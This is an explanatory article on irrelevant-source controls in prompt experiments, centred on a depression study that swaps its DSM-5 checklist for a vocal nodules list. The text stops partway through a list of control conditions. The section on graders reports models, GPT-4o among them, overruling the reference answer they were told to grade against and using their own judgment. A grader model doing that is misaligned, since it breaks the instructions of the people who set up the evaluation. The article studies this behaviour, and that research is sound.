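# Irrelevant-source controls: testing whether a language model uses the reference text in its prompt

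## Why researchers put off-topic text in a prompt

In an irrelevant-source control, researchers replace the reference text they expect to help a language model with text on another subject. If the model does about as well with the off-topic text, the content of the original text probably does not explain the model's performance. Researchers use this control because people who build tools on language models, including medical tools, often paste checklists, guidelines or articles into the prompt (the text a model receives before it answers), see better scores, and conclude that the model used the knowledge in them. The model may have used that knowledge, but better scores alone do not show that it did.

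Adding reference text to a prompt is called knowledge-augmented prompting, and the added text is the source. For example, in *Read, Diagnose and Chat*, Qin, Lan and colleagues (2023) asked a model whether a social media user was depressed. Their prompt contained the user's posts and a shortened list of the criteria for major depressive disorder from DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. The list is the source, and the model should apply it to the posts. Its nine lines include depressed mood, insomnia or oversleeping, fatigue and poor concentration. More recently, *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* did much the same with stronger models. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro rated transcripts of simulated psychiatric interviews, with definitions of the symptoms in the prompt.

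In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a search system picks the source for each question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, using Wikipedia cut into 21 million chunks of about a hundred words. A retriever scored the chunks against the question, and a second model wrote the answer from the question and the best few chunks. In mental health, Wang and Jiang (2026) describe a diagnostic tool in *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders* that searches a database of disorders and symptoms drawn from the current revision of DSM-5. The search is very important when building such a tool, but it makes less difference to the model that receives the results. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) note in *Latent learning* that each retrieved document is in effect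 just added in front of the question, much as a hand-typed checklist would be.

A model can also draw on its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and stores in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Lewis and colleagues found that when no retrieved document contained the answer to a question in one test set, their system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. A current model has almost certainly seen the DSM-5 criteria for depression many times during training.

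### What a better score leaves open

Suppose a model classifies 70 of 100 users correctly without the DSM-5 list and 78 with it. The list seems to have helped the model classify eight more users correctly. This experiment has two arms, one for each version of the prompt.

Perhaps the model did check the posts against the list, so that a complaint about lying awake now counted towards the line on insomnia. The answer would then have grounding, meaning that different content in the source would change it. *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Baek, Aji and Saffari, 2023) gives an example with GPT-3 and the musician Alex Chilton. Without a source, the model wrote that Chilton died in a car accident in 1979. With the correct facts in the prompt, it gave New Orleans, 2010 and a heart attack. When the researchers changed those facts, it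 gave Los Angeles, 2000 and pancreatic cancer. This is a single example, but it shows that grounding is separate from truth, since the last answer was false but as well grounded as the correct one before it.

The eight users could also have come from a surface cue, which is a feature of the source other than what it says about the case, such as its length, format or medical vocabulary. A block of clinical language might make a model answer more carefully, or it might just make the model choose "depressed" more often, which raises accuracy if the model had been choosing it too rarely. A list of symptoms of a quite different illness could conceivably do the same.

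Parametric knowledge, which a model acquires in training, also makes the result harder to interpret. If the model had already learned the nine criteria, the list added no information, and the model could have reached most of the 78 correct answers without it. At most, the list may have led the model to use what it had learned. A model that has memorized a source may also read the copy in its prompt faithfully and still score no higher than it would without that text.

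Comparing "source" with "no source" cannot separate these accounts, because adding a source changes everything at once. The new prompt has the criteria in it, but it is also longer, carries an extra heading and sounds more like a clinic. Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, show how much this can matter. They wrote 150 multiple-choice questions on Bangladeshi law and tested small models with no law in the prompt, with five sections of the relevant act, and with five sections of the same act after swapping out the one section that decides the question. A model got credit only if it chose the right answer under all four orderings of the options. The percentages for three of the models were:

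| Model | No law | Five sections, deciding one swapped out | Five sections, deciding one present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38.7 | 49.3 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 57.3 | 64.0 | 76.7 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 70.0 | 69.3 | 84.7 |

Scores rise by 15 to 19 points between the outer two columns, and without the middle column a researcher would credit the deciding section with the whole gain. That would be about right for Gemma, but the smallest Qwen model kept more than half of its gain when the deciding section was removed. Neighbouring sections of the same act may well contain hints, so the middle column tests a near-miss source (similar subject, wrong content) rather than an unrelated one. Mahadi and colleagues also tried irrelevant legal text of matched length on a separate set of bar examination questions. In Bangla, the same small Qwen model scored 3.5% with no law, 6.0% with the irrelevant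 text and 19.6% with the better of two search methods. The two results are not strictly comparable because the questions differ, but the choice of wrong text evidently affects the result.

Claims of benefit in psychiatry often take this form. *Aiding Large Language Models Using Clinical Scoresheets for Neurobehavioral Diagnostic Classification* (Lin, Rasool and colleagues, 2025) tests whether adding structured assessment scales improves a chatbot's diagnoses of autism, aphasia and depression. The review *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health* found that retrieved material such as DSM-5 criteria made answers more factual in some studies but added noise or lowered performance in others. In both cases, a comparison with a prompt that has no reference text would not show whether the content of the scales or criteria caused the change.

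### A placebo for prompts

An unrelated source in a prompt serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial. A patient who takes a new drug also gets a routine of taking pills and a reason to expect improvement, so the comparison group takes a pill that looks the same but lacks the drug. Similarly, an unrelated source is text on another subject that takes the relevant source's place in the prompt and is otherwise as similar to it as possible. *Does Rationale Quality Matter?*, a depression study by Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), used a list of signs of vocal nodules as the unrelated source. The list was given to a model that graded written explanations, not to one that diagnosed people.

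Some recent experimenters call their control text a "placebo". *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) tests whether a search system finds passages more easily when each one carries its chain of headings. The placebo is a real chain of headings from another document, with the same format, depth and spread of lengths. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) studies models that repair their own code. Before the test, the experimenters committed to crediting a text's content only if that text outperformed every one of its placebos.

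Epidemiology has a more exact version of the idea, the negative control exposure. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) trace the term's popularity to Marc Lipsitch and colleagues, who in 2010 borrowed the reasoning from laboratory scientists. In the laboratory, scientists would rerun an experiment with a key ingredient left out or neutralized, and any effect that still appeared had to come from something else. Epidemiologists usually cannot assign people to treatments, so they use another exposure as the control. A study of smoking in pregnancy, for example, might look at fathers who smoke as well as mothers. A father's smoking is associated with much the same income and household habits but has a far weaker physical effect on the fetus. If it predicts low birth weight just as strongly, household circumstances become the likelier explanation.

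According to Bots and colleagues, a control of this kind is valid only if the substitute exposure has no causal link to the outcome and shares the real exposure's sources of bias. Both conditions apply fairly well to prompts. An unrelated source should contain nothing that helps with the answer, and it should have the same surface cues as the relevant source.

Even randomly chosen facts can break the first condition. In an experiment by Baek and colleagues, accuracy on one set of questions, averaged over eleven models, was 29.55% with no facts, 37.22% with ten random facts and 47.94% with the facts their search method had selected. But the random facts were about the person or thing in the question, and about a quarter of the time the ten included one with the answer in it. The random facts produced about two fifths of the benefit, but that share can't be attributed simply to having any facts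 at all. Replacing the nine DSM-5 lines with a stanza of verse would break the second condition, because it would remove the clinical vocabulary and the list format along with the criteria, and researchers couldn't tell which of them had mattered.

Unlike a patient given a sugar pill, who cannot taste that the drug is missing, a model can read that the text is about something else and may react to that. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), researchers gave a model several candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and had it produce a final answer. For the placebo, they used solutions to other problems, similar in length to the real candidates. Accuracy with the placebo was 0.164 lower than with no candidates (on a scale from 0 to 1), and 104 of the 192 wrong answers matched an answer from one of the off-topic solutions. Accuracy with the real candidates was only 0.045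 higher than with the placebo, and the interval for that difference included zero. Because an unrelated source can affect a model's answers, an experiment also needs an arm with no source, to separate the effect of having some text there (the presence effect) from the effect of having the right text (the relevance effect).

A null result also needs careful interpretation, because two biases in opposite directions can cancel and leave an association near zero. *Negative controls* makes this point about epidemiology, and I expect it applies to prompts too.

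 Unrelated text might distract a model on some cases, make it more careful on others, and leave the average where it was.

### The precedent of 2021

*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) is the best-known early use of the control in question answering, and researchers still use its design. The paper describes a system that answered questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" in a paragraph or so, using seven retrieved Wikipedia passages. The system topped the public leaderboard, but replacing the retrieved passages with random ones from Wikipedia hardly changed its results. Its score on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with human-written answers, was 24.42 with the retrieved passages and 24.20 with the random ones. Human judges comparing the answers in pairs preferred the retrieved version by 40% to 33% at one setting of the model's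 randomness and the random version by 37% to 31% at another, with the rest ties.

Krishna and colleagues themselves stressed that ROUGE-L is a crude measure: repeating the question five times scored 20.0, better than an existing RAG system. A tie on ROUGE-L might therefore mean only that the measure misses the difference. But they also found that answers written from random passages shared 51.2% of their words with the passages the search had retrieved, against 52.3% for answers written from the retrieved passages, so the overlap owed almost nothing to reading them. Part of the explanation was that 81% of a sample of 300 test questions had a paraphrase among the training questions, which gave the system many chances to learn the answers beforehand. The generator was a 486-million-parameter model trained specially for the task, so its scores provide little evidence about the models of 2026.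 Their advice to run a control with random retrievals alongside the usual scores still applies.

### Control and stress test

Researchers also put irrelevant text into prompts as a stress test, which is easy to confuse with a control. A stress test measures how much harm the irrelevant text does, usually with the relevant source still in the prompt. A control replaces the relevant source with an unrelated one to help explain a claimed benefit. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) summarizes earlier stress-test findings that irrelevant passages can skew a model's answers even when the prompt also holds the useful information, and that the effect is strongest when the passages closely resemble that information.

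If researchers replace the source with unrelated text and accuracy doesn't drop, that is evidence against the claim that the source's content helped. If they keep the source and add unrelated text, the same result means the model handled the irrelevant text well.

*Found but Not Read* (2026) uses off-topic text as both a control and a stress test. The models there answer questions about long documents from images of the pages, and they do better when they also get text extracted from the document. As a control, the researchers supplied text from a different document in the same format. When none of the pages with the evidence had been retrieved, the models did no better with this text than with images alone, so the format by itself did not help. For the stress test, the researchers added the off-topic text when all the pages with the evidence were present. Scores changed by +0.019 on one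 set of questions and −0.017 on the other, and neither change was statistically reliable.

An experiment can be a control, a stress test, or both. *MedEvoEval* (2026) used a control to test simulated doctors that keep notes from past cases. With the number of notes held equal, relevant notes raised the mean score by 0.062 over notes that did not fit the case. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) served both purposes by having a model write reports on 100 chest X-rays. The model's score for the accuracy of its clinical findings was 0.201 when it had only the image, 0.402 when it also had relevant reports from other patients, and 0.043 when those reports did not match the case. These scores are strong evidence that the content of the retrieved reports mattered. The model also did badly on the experiment as a stress test, since every report written from mismatched material repeated at least one finding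 from it.

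## The vocal nodules test in a depression study

Song and colleagues used the vocal nodules list to test one component of a larger system. They wanted to train small language models to judge whether a Reddit post suggests major depressive disorder and to explain the judgment. Small models are cheap to run but write poor explanations, so the researchers used distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from explanations written by a large "teacher" model. But the teachers' explanations varied in quality. For the same post, a teacher might tie particular phrases to recognized symptoms of depression on one attempt and write vaguely about sadness on the next. The researchers suspected that vague explanations made poor training material, and they needed a way to sort thousands of explanations without paying experts to read them all.

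A teacher model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B) read a post, answered yes or no to whether its writer was likely to have very severe major depressive disorder, and explained its answer. It did this ten times for each depression post, with enough randomness that the explanations differed. A grader model, GPT-4o, then scored each explanation from 1 to 10 against a checklist of DSM-5 symptoms. The highest-scoring explanation went into the training set for a student model (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B).

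The study tested 27 combinations of three teachers, three students and three wordings of the teacher's prompt. Choosing the best of ten explanations raised the student's accuracy on unseen posts in 26 of them. With GPT-4o as teacher and the plainest wording, Mistral-7B rose from 86.6% to 91.0%, which is better than GPT-4o's own 86.9%. The grader's scores therefore seem to have been useful, but we can't tell from the gains whether the checklist contributed. GPT-4o already knows a good deal about depression and might have picked the same explanations without it.

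To find out how much the checklist mattered, the researchers had GPT-4o grade explanations with five different checklists in turn, including one for vocal nodules. They changed only the checklist in the grader's prompt. No student learned from explanations that GPT-4o had chosen with the vocal nodules checklist.

### The grader's prompt

In the prompt, the researchers tell GPT-4o that it is a clinical psychologist with expertise in diagnosing major depressive disorder. Its task is to score a piece of reasoning about a possible case "based on symptom identification and logical analysis", and to return the score without comment. A heading, "Symptom Checklist", comes next, with the list below it. Then come the rubric, the post and the explanation to be graded. The rubric has five bands of three lines each, and exactly one line in each band mentions the checklist:

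| Score | Line about the checklist | Other two lines, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | No reference to checklist | Unclear or disconnected; mostly subjective |
| 3–4 | Mentions symptoms without connecting them to the checklist | Some relevant points, large gaps; misses several key symptoms |
| 5–6 | Basic references to the checklist | Relevant but not insightful; logical but shallow |
| 7–8 | Alignment with the checklist | Accurate with minor omissions; covers key symptoms |
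| 9–10 | Clear alignment with the checklist | Highly relevant and comprehensive; covers key and minor symptoms with clear evidence |

GPT-4o could apply most of the other ten lines with any list in the slot, or with none. This matters when interpreting the scores it gave with the wrong list.

### Five checklists, one of them mislabeled

The relevant source was a nine-line summary of the DSM-5 criteria for depression. The researchers also tried the PHQ-9, a nine-item screening form that patients fill in themselves. It covers the same symptoms in plainer words. For example, a DSM-5 line about significant changes in weight or appetite becomes "Poor appetite or overeating".

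Two lists served as near-miss sources. One gave the DSM-5 criteria for generalized anxiety disorder in seven lines, three of which (tiredness, disturbed sleep and trouble concentrating) are also symptoms of depression. The other was titled "DSM-5 diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia", but its criteria are for a different illness. Its first line requires one or more delusions lasting at least a month, and its second requires that "Criterion A for schizophrenia has never been met". Criterion A requires two or more symptoms from a group that includes delusions, hallucinations and disorganized speech. It is the core of the schizophrenia diagnosis, so a person who fits the printed list cannot have schizophrenia.

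The printed list matches the manual's criteria for delusional disorder, a condition of persistent false beliefs with otherwise fairly normal functioning. SAMHSA's *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Psychotic Disorders* (2016), a US government comparison of the manual's editions, lists five criteria for the disorder, A to E, and the five printed paragraphs follow them almost word for word. If GPT-4o received the list as printed, the study has no result for schizophrenia, but it still has one for a psychotic disorder that is not depression, which is roughly what the researchers wanted from that arm. The table below puts the original label in quotation marks.

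The unrelated source listed seven signs of vocal nodules, which are benign growths on the vocal folds: hoarseness, a tired voice, strain or pain in the throat, a reduced vocal range, frequent throat clearing, a history of overusing the voice, and a dry or irritated throat. The researchers took the signs from Wikipedia and classed them as irrelevant to depression. That may not be entirely true, but it is close enough for interpreting the results.

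### Agreement with experts

To compare the grader with human judgment, the researchers had two experts with degrees in psychology each rate 270 explanations, 30 from each of nine student models. Three models had no special training, three were trained on ordinary teacher explanations, and three were trained on the explanations that GPT-4o scored highest. The experts rated each explanation from 0 to 3 on consistency, reliability and what the study calls "professionality". An explanation scored 0 for professionality if it lacked evidence or omitted critical symptoms, and 3 if it included all the supporting evidence in the post.

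The comparison uses the Spearman correlation, which depends only on rank order. It is 1 if the grader and the experts rank the explanations the same way and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

| Checklist in the grader's prompt | Correlation with experts' professionality ratings | Correlation with scores from the DSM-5 depression list |
|---|---|---|
| DSM-5 criteria for depression | 0.565 | 1 |
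| PHQ-9 screening form for depression | 0.470 | 0.716 |
| DSM-5 criteria for anxiety | 0.413 | 0.563 |
| DSM-5 criteria for "schizophrenia" | 0.383 | 0.513 |
| Signs of vocal nodules | 0.172 | 0.307 |

The first figure in the right-hand column is 1 by definition, since it compares the DSM-5 scores with themselves. The figures in both columns fall as the lists become less relevant, and Song and colleagues conclude that a relevant source is important for accurate grading.

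The relevance effect, measured as agreement with the experts, is large: 0.565 minus 0.172, or 0.393. With the vocal nodules list, GPT-4o agreed with the experts no better than some crude automatic measures tried on the same task. Cosine similarity, which compares texts numerically, reached 0.180, and BLEU, which counts overlapping strings of words, reached 0.257. The right-hand column also shows an effect, without relying on the experts. If GPT-4o had ignored the checklist, changing it would have left the order of the explanations about the same and the correlation near 1, but the correlation fell to 0.307. The grader's scores were therefore grounded in the list, at least in the sense that a different list changed them.

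The *depression criteria* may not account for the whole 0.393. The "schizophrenia" list describes no symptoms of depression and mentions major depressive episodes only once, in a line that limits how long they may last. An explanation of why someone seems depressed should match this list hardly better than it matches a list about hoarseness, yet agreement with the experts was 0.211 higher with the "schizophrenia" list, more than half of the total gap. Possibly any psychiatric list prompts GPT-4o to draw on its parametric knowledge of psychiatry, or the vocal nodules list may have been odd enough to make its answers worse. Measured against the "schizophrenia" list, the effect of having the right criteria is 0.182.

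Replacing the DSM-5 list with the PHQ-9, which lists the same nine symptoms, lowered agreement with the experts by 0.095, about a quarter of the drop with the vocal nodules list. Scores from the DSM-5 and PHQ-9 lists correlated at only 0.716. Some of the differences in this table may therefore come from a list's wording rather than the illness it describes.

The experts' ratings aren't independent of the checklists either, because the experts used the DSM-5 and the PHQ-9 to decide what counted as a symptom. This doesn't undermine a test of whether the grader follows its source, since a grader that applies the DSM-5 list should agree with people who also apply it. But it means that 0.565 measures agreement with two people using much the same criteria, not whether the explanations would help a clinician.

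### Why the unrelated list did not score zero

GPT-4o's vocal nodules scores had a correlation of 0.172 with the experts' order, which is small but statistically distinguishable from zero. Scores that followed the rubric literally should have been nearly useless. An explanation of depression does not mention hoarseness or a reduced vocal range, so it makes "no reference to checklist" and belongs in the 1–2 band. If GPT-4o had given almost every explanation a 1, there would have been hardly any order to compare with the experts'.

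One possible reason is that GPT-4o followed the rest of the prompt. The researchers had told it that the explanations were about major depressive disorder and asked it to judge their clarity, depth, evidence and logic. It could judge these even with a list about the throat in the prompt, and experts presumably also prefer explanations that are clear and cite evidence.

Another possibility is that GPT-4o followed the rubric literally. Scores of 3–4 are for explanations that mention symptoms "without connecting to checklist". Suppose one explanation notes that the writer has no energy and feels worthless, and another says only that the writer sounds unhappy. Neither connects to the vocal nodules list, but the first mentions symptoms, so a literal grader could give it a 3 and the vaguer one a 1. Experts would also rank the first one higher. Spearman correlations depend only on the order of the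 scores, so a grader that never went above 4 could still agree with the experts to some extent.

The published figures can also be used to calculate a partial correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores agree after removing whatever a third set can account for. Here it tests whether the vocal nodules scores agree with the experts in any way that the DSM-5 scores do not already capture. Song and colleagues do not report this partial correlation. It and the other tests below were calculated for this reference from their rounded correlations.

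(0.172 − 0.565 × 0.307) / √((1 − 0.565²) × (1 − 0.307²)) = −0.0015 / 0.785 ≈ −0.002

The result is almost zero, so the DSM-5 scores account for almost all of the agreement between the experts and the vocal nodules scores. The reverse calculation, which removes what the vocal nodules scores can account for, lowers the agreement between the experts and the DSM-5 scores only from 0.565 to 0.546. The floor of 0.172 therefore represents a small part of what the grader was doing with the correct list.

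The calculation does not identify the shared part. It could be general quality of reasoning, or GPT-4o's knowledge of depression, which would influence its scores whichever list it saw. It could also be a surface cue in the explanations, such as length or layout. Such a cue could matter here because the 270 explanations came from very different models. Average professionality ratings ran from 1.56 to 1.77 for the untrained students, from 1.85 to 1.97 for those with ordinary distillation, and from 2.44 to 2.73 for those trained on the top-scoring explanations. If GPT-4o gave higher scores to the style of the better-trained students, its scores would show some agreement with the experts' even if that style had nothing to do with symptoms. Correlations calculated separately for each student model would remove this source of agreement, but the study does not report them.

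The experts also rated explanations for consistency, which concerns whether an explanation is readable and supports its own verdict. With the DSM-5 list, GPT-4o's scores correlated with those ratings at 0.431. For the swapped lists, the researchers reported only the correlation with professionality. If the scores from the vocal nodules list had kept most of their correlation with consistency while losing most of their correlation with professionality, they would probably reflect general quality.

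### How firm the differences are

It isn't clear how many explanations the table covers. The experts rated 270, but the significance markings suggest a smaller number. With 270 explanations, a correlation of 0.172 would be significant at the 1% level, but the researchers mark it as significant only at 5%. In their comparison with cruder measures such as BLEU, 0.232 is significant at the 0.1% level and 0.180 is not significant at 1%, which is possible only with a sample of about 198 to 205. The tests here therefore assume 200.

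With that sample, the 95% interval around 0.172 runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.30, so the floor is quite uncertain. The partial correlation is about zero, with a margin of error of about 0.14 either way.

Comparing two of the correlations needs a test that allows for their dependence, since both use the same explanations and the same expert ratings. Williams's test does this. Call the two correlations with the experts *a* and *b*, the correlation between the two sets of grader scores *c*, and the number of explanations *n*. Then

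t = (a − b) × √[ (n − 1)(1 + c) / ( 2D(n − 1)/(n − 3) + m²(1 − c)³ ) ]

where *m* is the average of *a* and *b*, and D = 1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc. With 200 explanations, a value of *t* above about 1.97 is significant at the 5% level. The test assumes ordinary correlations, so its results for rank correlations are approximate.

| Checklist | Drop in agreement with experts, compared with the DSM-5 depression list | Williams's t (n = 200) | Partial correlation with experts, given the DSM-5 scores |
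|---|---|---|---|
| Vocal nodules | 0.393 | 5.6 | 0.00 |
| "Schizophrenia" | 0.182 | 3.1 | 0.13 |
| Anxiety | 0.152 | 2.8 | 0.14 |
| PHQ-9 | 0.095 | 2.1 | 0.11 |

The DSM-5 list's advantage over the vocal nodules list is very unlikely to be due to chance, and its advantage over the two near-miss lists is also fairly secure. Chance alone would produce an advantage at least as large as the one over PHQ-9 about 3% of the time, so that result would not be significant after correcting for four comparisons. If the researchers used all 270 explanations, *t* rises to 6.5 for vocal nodules and 2.5 for PHQ-9, and these conclusions hardly change.

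Another comparison, between vocal nodules and "schizophrenia", bears on whether a psychiatric list without depression symptoms still helps. Testing the difference requires the correlation between the two sets of scores, which the study does not give. If the scores were uncorrelated, *t* would be about 2.3, and any positive correlation would make it larger. So the difference is probably real, even though only one list represents each kind of text.

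The partial correlations in the last three rows are small and positive, but none is clearly different from zero. They might mean that a related list captures something the DSM-5 list misses, or just that two noisy gradings together are more accurate than one.

### What the experiment leaves open

The most serious gap is the lack of an arm with no checklist, without which a presence effect can't be calculated. If GPT-4o with no list would have agreed with the experts at 0.50, then its parametric knowledge accounted for nearly all the agreement, the DSM-5 list added only 0.065, and the vocal nodules list lowered agreement by drawing GPT-4o away from what it already knew. If it would have reached only 0.20, then the vocal nodules list barely lowered agreement and the DSM-5 list added a great deal. The published results are equally consistent with both possibilities. Adding the arm would require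 carefully rewriting the rubric, which refers to the checklist in every band.

The study used only one unrelated list, so we also can't tell whether an effect comes from the list being off-topic or from something else about it. Besides covering a different subject, the vocal nodules list has two fewer lines than the DSM-5 list and comes from an encyclopedia. Most of its lines begin with a verb ("Experiences", "Notices", "Feels"), while most of the DSM-5 lines name a symptom. An altered source, such as the DSM-5 list with one criterion changed, would have kept those features the same.

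The study also doesn't report how many explanations received each score. Those counts would help to choose between the accounts of the floor. If nearly every vocal nodules score was between 1 and 4, GPT-4o was probably applying the checklist lines of the rubric. If the scores were spread from 1 to 10, it was largely ignoring those lines.

Finally, the control tests only the grading step. To learn whether the checklist's content improved the detection of depression, the researchers could have used the vocal nodules list to choose explanations, trained students on them, and compared their accuracy with that of students trained on explanations chosen with the DSM-5 list. In a similar experiment, they trained students on the *lowest*-scoring explanations. Those students were often the least accurate, and the students trained on the highest-scoring explanations were the most accurate with every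 pairing of teacher and student. This is good evidence that GPT-4o's scores carried useful information, but it doesn't show how much of that information came from the DSM-5 list, because GPT-4o had the same list in both cases.

### Graders that overrule their reference

Researchers have since used question answering to test more directly whether GPT-4o would set aside a checklist it was told to use. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen grader models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and told them to mark the candidate correct if it agreed with the reference. The researchers then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. In a random swap, they used another answer of the same type from the same set of questions, so a question about a goalkeeper might have a reference naming someone who never played football. In a plausible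 swap, they used a believable error, such as a different famous goalkeeper.

For every question they wrote one candidate that agreed with the true answer and one that agreed with the replacement. A grader that follows its reference should accept whichever candidate matches, true or false. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the graders lost when a random swap replaced the true reference:

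| Grader | Search questions (NQ-Open) | School science (SciQ) | Facts about people and things (PopQA) | Changing and stable facts (FreshQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

GPT-4o, in the same August 2024 version that Song and colleagues list among their models, did worst on three of the four sets. On the science questions, when the reference was wrong, it correctly rejected the true answer 85.5% of the time, since that answer did not match the reference. But it accepted the answer that did match only 14.0% of the time. It seems to have required a candidate to fit both the reference and its own knowledge, and so it rejected nearly everything. On the same questions, Qwen-2.5-72B accepted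 the true answer about 77% of the time despite the mismatch, which looks much more like ignoring the reference.

If GPT-4o treated the vocal nodules list in the same way, it would have marked most explanations down for not matching the list, while still ranking them partly by its own criteria. That would produce low scores with a weak relation to the experts' ratings, which fits the 0.172. This is only an analogy, because the list of throat symptoms is irrelevant to the task but doesn't contradict what the model learned in training, as a wrong reference answer does.

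Lee and colleagues have good evidence that conflict with parametric knowledge causes the failures. When they replaced the reference with the grader's own answer, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared, so the graders could evidently carry out the procedure. Losses were also smaller for facts that change quickly, where parametric knowledge is probably weaker. Losses were generally larger for random swaps than for plausible ones, so the graders followed the reference less when it was more absurd. This is relevant to a control that uses deliberately absurd text.

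Changing the instructions helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to base its verdict solely on the reference cut its loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step raised that loss to 66.2, although it reduced the loss on PopQA. In one example, the question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped reference and the candidate answer were both "Bing Russell". GPT-4o judged the candidate incorrect on the grounds that the reference was wrong and the enemy should be Shere Khan.

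Larger models were not reliably better at following the reference. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B were much better, but Qwen-3-4B, a smaller reasoning model, still lost 40 points on science. Repeating the vocal nodules test with a current grader might therefore produce a floor lower than 0.172. The drop would reflect a change in how closely the grader follows instructions, and would not necessarily mean that the DSM-5 list had become more useful.

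A grader that follows a reference closely can make mistakes when the reference is incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes 26 answers that human annotators judged factually correct even though they did not match the reference answers. Grader models given only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while graders given retrieved facts instead gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. Across 624 answers, graders that used the references to mark each answer right or wrong wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references had gaps.

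A short symptom list has such gaps too. In a worked example, Song and colleagues mark a student model's point about hopelessness as a sign of depression outside the diagnostic criteria. The nine DSM-5 lines in their prompt do not mention hopelessness, but the opening item of the PHQ-9 does. A grader that used only the DSM-5 list would give no credit for that point, while one drawing on its own knowledge of depression probably would.

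## Choosing the unrelated text

The vocal nodules list that Song and colleagues used differed from the depression criteria in subject, length (84 words against 113) and origin, and any of these differences could have lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the experts. A comparison with control text measures the combined effect of all the differences between the two texts, so the choice of control determines what the experiment tests.

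### Seven kinds of control text

In the table, a "case" is one patient, post or question.

| Control text | What it keeps | What it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed article on another condition | The general form of a medical source | The criteria for the condition being studied | Any quirk of that article affects every case |
| A random entry from the same knowledge base | House style, format, much of the vocabulary | The subject | The entry may happen to bear on the case |
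| Another case's source | The whole set of texts | The match between text and case | It may contain the other case's answer |
| The right source with its sentences shuffled | Every sentence, and so nearly every fact | The order | It is still relevant |
| Fluent text without facts | Length and readable prose | Information | It is hard to write in the style of a real source |
| Random words or blanks | Length | Meaning, grammar and format | It looks like a fault in the prompt |
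| A near-miss source | Subject area, vocabulary, format | The particular facts the case needs | It may share some of those facts |

A fixed article makes sense when the relevant source is fixed too, as the DSM-5 list was for the grader. In RAG the source changes from case to case, so it is usually better to reassign the sources among the cases. Both arms then contain the same texts and can't differ in average length, vocabulary or quality. If three patients have sources A, B and C, the first could get B, the second C and the third A. This is called a derangement, a reordering in which nothing stays in its original place. A plain random shuffle is less suitable because it leaves an average of one case with its own source, however many cases there are. That hardly matters with 2,000 cases, but with 20 it means that an average of 5% of the control arm gets the right source.

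Reassignment also requires cases that differ from one another. If every patient in a study may have depression, most of the sources will be about depression, and most of the text in the "unrelated" arm will be relevant.

Unrelated text taken from another case can also introduce that case's answer. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, the prompt gave each solution's final answer in a header, which may partly explain why more than half of the model's wrong answers matched an answer from an off-topic solution. A separate test in the paper used wrong solutions to the right problem and changed only the value in the answer field. The model became 6.8 percentage points more likely to give the new value (95% interval 2.3 to 11.8). A retrieved patient record that states a diagnosis could have a similar effect.

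Shuffling the sentences of the correct source tests whether their order matters, as it might in a treatment guideline with several steps. Shuffling the DSM-5 list would test almost nothing, because its nine criteria mean the same thing in any order.

Fluent text without facts is more useful as a control for length. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 400 records one at a time and had it number them. The model never lost count in 20 runs with no added text, but it lost count in all 20 runs with a block of irrelevant text before each record. In a follow-up under the same disruption, the model made counting errors in 15 of 20 runs, and in none when each message began with a reminder of the correct count. The reminder also did better than neutral text of the same length, so its benefit came from the number and not just from the added length.

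Replacing the source with blanks may itself affect performance. Serval cites 2025 work by Du and colleagues in which a longer prompt lowered performance even when the added length was whitespace. The model may also respond as if the prompt were broken when nothing follows a "Symptom Checklist" heading. Even an arm with no source usually needs some text in its place. Mahadi and colleagues used the words "NO CONTEXT PROVIDED" in brackets.

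A near-miss source is the most demanding control for a claim about specific content, because it removes the least from the original text. When Mahadi and colleagues replaced the deciding section of an act, only the loss of that section could explain a drop in accuracy. If accuracy doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret, because both sources may contain the necessary facts.

### O'Hare's five blocks

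O'Hare (2026), in *The Copy Ceiling*, tried several of these controls on the same questions. The system under test finds relevant entries in a knowledge base of 8,146 concepts, most of it written by language models, and puts a block of about 1,100 tokens (words or parts of words) into the prompt. The test used 57 questions: 24 on specialist topics that the knowledge base covers in depth, and 33 on topics that it covers thinly. Qwen3.8-27B wrote the answers and GPT-4.1 scored them from 0 to 5 against reference answers. Apart from an arm with no block, the experiment had these five arms:

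- The true block was the one the system had retrieved for the question.
- The shuffled block had the same sentences in a different order.
- The masked block had labels of the form "Entity-1" in place of the names of its main concepts.
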